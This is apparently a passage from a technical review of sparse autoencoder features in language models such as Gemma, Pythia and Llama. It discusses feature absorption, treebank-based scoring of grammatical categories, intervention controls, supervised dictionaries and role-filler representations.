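
Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature looks right on nearly every example. It happens when one category always comes with another, as "children" always comes with "plural". Suppose the directions for "children" and "plural" are at right angles and each has a strength of 1 on the word "children". With two separate features, the L1 penalty would be 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions, with a strength of √2, would reconstruct the same vector with a penalty of 1.41λ. In a JumpReLU dictionary, the penalty would fall further, from 2λ to λ. Training therefore favours switching the plural feature off on "children" and adding the plural direction to the "children" feature.

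Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. When the second direction occurred only together with the first, the SAE's feature for the first direction switched off whenever the second was present.

The same thing happens in Gemma. One feature detects words that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but on "short" it is off and a feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's does, but the "short" feature is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of "short", but that effect was no longer significant once the researchers had taken the "starts with S"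 direction out of the feature. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

Absorption could also explain some of the single-word features, such as "athletes", in the Pythia circuit for relative clauses. If the general plural features are off on "athletes", the "athletes" feature has probably absorbed the plural direction, and a circuit with only the general features would fail on that word. If they are on, the "athletes" feature only adds to their effect. An analyst could check the activations to see which is true, then repeat the "short" experiment with the plural direction and the verb score.

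That experiment has to use fairly early layers. Chanin and colleagues couldn't apply their measure beyond layer 17 of Gemma, because attention had already copied the letter information to a later token, so changing the original word had little effect. In the relative-clause sentences, grammatical number reaches the last word at around layer 16. The measure also misses cases where the general feature is weakly active instead of off, or where several specific features together represent the information, so the true rate of absorption is probably higher than the measured rate.

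A Matryoshka SAE should have less absorption, because a plural feature in its first group can't rely on a "children" feature outside that group.

### Parts of speech and the problem of detecting words

A feature can get a high score for a part of speech without representing any grammar. If "the" makes up 60% of the determiners in a text, a feature that activates on every "the" and no other word has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75 for determiners. This is less of a problem for nouns, because even a common noun makes up a tiny share of the category.

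Bondielli and colleagues tested for this in the most direct comparison of SAE features with a treebank in this report. They used GUM, an English treebank of 252,284 words from many genres, and a dictionary of 131,072 features for layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. For each of the 17 parts of speech in Universal Dependencies, they trained a linear classifier on the features to separate words with that label from all other words. F1 was high for most categories and highest for punctuation and closed classes such as determiners, which have few members. Among the open classes, F1 was highest for nouns and verbs.

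As a control, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and trained the classifiers again. A classifier that had only memorised words would do as well on the random labels as on the real ones. They conclude that memorisation can't account for the results.

Another useful control compares the same word in different grammatical roles. Universal Dependencies labels "that" as a pronoun in "the girls that I saw", a conjunction in "I said that I left" and a determiner in "that girl". A feature that responds only to the word "that" has the same value in all three, so any difference in a feature's value must come from the context. A baseline that gives each word its most common label shows how much of a score the word alone can explain, and the analyst should discount that part.

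The classifiers used a group of features for each category, and the researchers found no one-to-one match between features and parts of speech. To measure a group's size, they ranked the features by their weight in the classifier and counted how many they needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the words in the category. This count measures recall but not precision. For example, five features that were each active on a random half of all words would cover 97% of any category. The researchers therefore also measured how often each group was active on other parts of speech, and found overlap between related categories.

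The choice of layer may also have made a one-to-one match less likely. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where much of the activation probably relates to the next word, while the labels describe the current one. At the word "sees", for example, a late feature may represent the coming plural verb "have". Repeating the study on an early layer could reveal simpler features for nouns and verbs.

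### Using edited sentences as labels

Treebanks don't label everything a linguist might want to test. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) made their own labels by writing sentences with a grammatical property and editing each one to remove it, such as changing "is eaten" to "eats" to remove a passive. They wrote 50 sentence pairs for each of 145 properties (99 in English and 46 in Chinese) and used dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

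Each feature's score combines two probabilities, sufficiency and necessity, with the same formula as F1 (the harmonic mean). Sufficiency is the probability that the feature is on in the original sentence, given that it is off in the edited one. Necessity is the probability that the feature is off in the edited sentence, given that it is on in the original.

The feature for plural people shows how sufficiency and necessity relate to recall and precision. Suppose the original sentences have plural nouns, the edited versions have singular ones, and 12 of the 50 pairs are about people. If the feature is on in just those 12 originals and in none of the edited sentences, its sufficiency is 12/50 = 0.24, its necessity is 12/12 = 1, and its combined score is 0.39. As before, a feature can score high on one measure while covering little of the category.

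The selected features had high average scores:

| Type of property | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology (word forms) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Semantics | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Pragmatics | 0.79 | 0.70 |

These averages cover only the features that ranked highest in the search, so they don't describe typical ones. The edits can also make a feature that detects a word look like one that detects a grammatical property. Changing "is eaten" to "eats" removes the word "is", so a feature for "is" could get a perfect score for the passive. To guard against such mistakes, Jing and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o check the ten best features for each property. Adding sentences like "is eating", which contain "is" but aren't passive, would be a more reliable check.

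They also compared the features for 24 properties that English and Chinese share, and found less overlap between the two languages for morphology and syntax than for semantics and pragmatics. This doesn't fit easily with the large overlap that Brinkmann and colleagues found for grammatical number, but Chinese rarely marks number on nouns, and the two studies used different dictionaries and different ways of choosing features.

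### Interventions and what to compare them with

A high detection score describes when a feature is active, which can differ from what the feature does. Jing and colleagues therefore set features to 10 or to 0 and had GPT-4o judge whether the property became more or less prominent in the model's output. These are the success rates for the two grammatical properties, with random features from the same layer as a control:

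| Property | Set to 10 | Control | Set to 0 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% |
| Linking verb | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% |

They report clear causal effects for all the features they tested, but the evidence for past tense is weak. Setting that feature to 0 made a 4-point difference, which is only two trials out of 50. Removing random features also seemed to "succeed" almost half the time, so a comparison with this control is essential. The researchers think lower text quality may have caused the judge to make mistakes. The verb score for agreement avoids this problem because it doesn't need a judge.

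If a category is split between several features, changing them together should have a larger effect than changing one. Jing and colleagues tried this with up to four features for similes and for politeness, but the advantage over random features hardly grew.

A random feature is often too easy a comparison because it may be weak or inactive on the token being tested. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, paired each feature with another from the same layer that was active on the same token and had a matching size. They studied features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B whose weights suggested that they promote a coherent group of tokens. In 88–100% of the pairs, removing the feature changed the logit of its main token more than removing its partner did. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the partners.

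This test was still lenient because it used the text on which each feature is strongest and measured a token chosen to suit that feature, not its partner. An agreement study could make the test harder by choosing a partner that also promotes verbs but doesn't distinguish singular from plural.

Liu and Deng also point out that a feature can change which tokens attention heads attend to without promoting any recognisable group of tokens. A feature that scores well as a subject detector could work this way, so the analyst should let attention change when testing it.

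### Building a dictionary from the labels

If no SAE feature matches "plural subject", it helps to know what a good match would look like. Makelov and colleagues answer this by building a supervised dictionary, whose directions come from known labels. The direction for a label is the average activation on examples with the label, minus the average over all examples:

$$u_{\text{plural}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{plural subject}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

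For agreement, an analyst could compute directions from the activations on "sees" for the subject's number, the attractor's number and the type of modifier. Each activation is then roughly the overall average plus one direction for each of these properties. The sentences have to be balanced, because if plural subjects usually came with plural attractors, the direction for plural subjects would also contain information about the attractor.

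Makelov and colleagues then test a dictionary in two ways. They replace activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. They also remove the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation and the reconstruction error, and measure how much of the preference disappears. The same tests apply to SAEs and supervised dictionaries because both have the same form.

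One test of this approach used GPT-2 Small and the task of naming the person who receives something. Editing the relevant information with some SAEs trained on sentences from the task worked about as well as editing it with the supervised dictionary. The SAEs also tended to learn directions with large values and to split single concepts into many features. Both tendencies would be a problem for studying agreement if grammatical number is a small part of the activation, so training an SAE on agreement sentences seems worth trying.

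Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, made a similar comparison for syntactic positions. Their sentences all have the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They hypothesise that a model represents a sentence as a set of pairs, each with a role (such as subject) and a filler (the word in that role):

$$h \approx W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

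Here $f_i$ is the vector for the word, $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The matrix $W$ and bias $b$ turn the result into an activation.

The researchers trained ordinary TopK SAEs and supervised SAEs, which have an extra training goal that ties features to pairs such as "actor as subject". They built a third kind directly from the formula. Their quality score is the probability that a feature is stronger on a sentence with its pair than on one without it, so random guessing would score 50%. The first three models produce vectors for whole sentences. For the other three, which are language models, they used the activation on the final full stop.

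| Model | TopK | Supervised | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.52% | 99.99% | 99.77% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.63% | 97.26% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.84% | 99.40% | 99.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.11% | 99.78% | 94.92% |
| OLMo2-13B | 93.97% | 99.85% | 99.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.94% | 99.45% | 99.92% |

For ModernBERT, the TopK SAE explained slightly more of the variance than the supervised one (98% against 97%), but its features matched the pairs much less closely. The activations contained the information, but the TopK SAE divided it up differently. Solinsky and Pakhomov use a Cliff's delta threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to a quality of 85%. The average TopK feature for two of the six models would fall below that threshold.

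The formula also shows how a model could represent "subject" without a feature for it. Take two words, actor = (1, 0) and chef = (0, 1), and two roles, subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Multiplying them gives four separate vectors:

| Pair | Vector |
|---|---|
| Actor as subject | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Actor as object | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Chef as subject | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Chef as object | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

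A linear probe can detect subjects perfectly by adding the first and third numbers, but a sparse dictionary will probably learn one feature for each pair of word and role. With 77 equally common words, each subject feature would detect subjects with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/77, for an F1 of 0.03. Every feature would therefore score very poorly against the treebank, even though each one encodes the role.

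In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is always the first noun and the object is always the second, so they can't show whether the features track grammatical role or just position. Passive sentences or relative clauses would separate the two. Scoring the same features on "the chef that the actor will see" would be a good first test.

### Untrained models and new seeds

A feature can match a label because of the input text or the training of the dictionary, even if the model has learned nothing. Training an SAE on a randomly initialised model helps to detect this. Such a model has learned no grammar, but it still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can learn features for words like "the" and "girls", which could score well for determiners or plural nouns. Only the improvement over the untrained model is evidence of learned grammar. This control is especially important given the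 earlier result that SAEs explained about as much variance in an untrained copy of Pythia-70M as in the trained one.

The untrained model should do worst where the word alone doesn't determine the label, as with the different uses of "that". However, a random attention layer still mixes in some information from earlier words, so even a small success on such cases needs to be compared with the untrained model's results.

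Retraining the SAE with a different random seed tests whether a feature depends on chance. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) compare two dictionaries by finding each feature's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary and averaging the cosine similarities. They cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data learned substantially different dictionaries, and propose a training method to make them more consistent. The method aligns the direction that activates a feature with the direction the feature writes by keeping their dot product at 1. In Gemma-2-2B, this made dictionaries with 65,000 features more similar across seeds.

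An average over a whole dictionary is weak evidence about any one grammatical feature. For agreement, the analyst should find the plural feature's nearest neighbour in the new dictionary, then repeat the treebank scoring and the patching experiment with that neighbour. If the new dictionary has separate plural features for people and objects where the old dictionary had a single one, the split is probably due to chance.

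Finding the same feature in dictionaries trained from different seeds can't rule out every artefact. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so a plural feature might fail to fire on some plural nouns in every dictionary. Changing the sparsity rule or the dictionary size is a better test for problems that come from the training objective.

### One detector for prepositional phrases and relative clauses

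In Pythia and Gemma, Marks and colleagues found features that respond to the start of both prepositional phrases and relative clauses. These features contributed to the high overlap between the two circuits. Universal Dependencies gives "near the cars" and "that the managers like" different labels, so each of these features would have low precision for at least one label. The model may fail to represent the distinction, or it may have a category that linguists would also recognise, covering anything that modifies a noun.

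Prepositional phrases that modify a verb can help decide. "Near the teacher" modifies "girls" in "The girls near the teacher" but "sat" in "The girls sat near the teacher". Suppose a text has 300 prepositional phrases that modify nouns, 200 that modify verbs, and 100 relative clauses. One feature marks noun modifiers, with a few mistakes. It is active at the start of 270, 20 and 90 of them, respectively. Another simply responds to prepositions and relative pronouns, so it is active on all 600. These are their F1 scores:

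| Label | Noun-modifier feature | Word feature |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase modifying a noun | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Relative clause | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Either of the above | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Any preposition or relative pronoun | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The combined labels clearly separate the two features, although neither fits any single original label in the treebank. The test could be extended to other modifiers, since a feature for noun modifiers should also respond to "sitting" in "the girls sitting outside".

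A model could have a perfect noun-modifier feature and still distinguish prepositional phrases from relative clauses. The next verb agrees with "girls" after "The girls near the teacher" but with "teacher" after "The girls that the teacher", so a model that gets both right must have distinguished them by then, either through other features or through the pattern of attention. Once the modifier ends, the next verb has to agree with "girls" in both cases, so the distinction no longer matters and a shared category is useful.

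Swapping the shared feature's value between the two structures would test this account. The swap should have little effect on the verb that follows the whole modifier. If it makes the model treat "teacher" as the subject of the next verb, the feature must encode some of the difference between the structures.

### When the dictionary and the linguist disagree

A mismatch can come from the dictionary or from the model. If a linear probe or a supervised direction finds a category that no SAE feature matches, the dictionary is the more likely cause. This seems to be common. In the first-letter experiments, no SAE feature performed as well as the linear probes. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews a larger comparison on Gemma-2-9B. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from, and across 113 tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did no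 better than those trained on the original activations.

A probe can also find a category that the model doesn't use, so the analyst still has to intervene on the probe's direction. If changing that direction for plural subjects changes the verb in new sentences, the model has something close to the linguist's category, and the SAE has divided it up badly.

If the supervised direction also fails, the model may be using other categories, though a nonlinear representation could give the same result. The features for "unmarked verb forms" in the Pythia circuit are a plausible example, because grouping the plural "have" with the infinitive would help a model predict words. This explanation becomes more convincing if the grouping appears in several dictionaries and predicts the model's behavior on untested verbs.

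A feature can disagree with a treebank's labels and still match an analysis that linguists use. Universal Dependencies labels "that" in "the girls that I saw" as a pronoun, while many linguists treat it as the same kind of word as the "that" in "I said that I left". A feature active on both would score lower against the treebank but fit the second analysis.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts a researcher couldn't specify in advance. An analyst who only wants to know whether Pythia represents plural subjects would do better to train a probe and intervene on the direction it finds. A dictionary is more useful when the model groups words in a way the treebank doesn't label, such as a category of plural nouns for people and the organisations they form.
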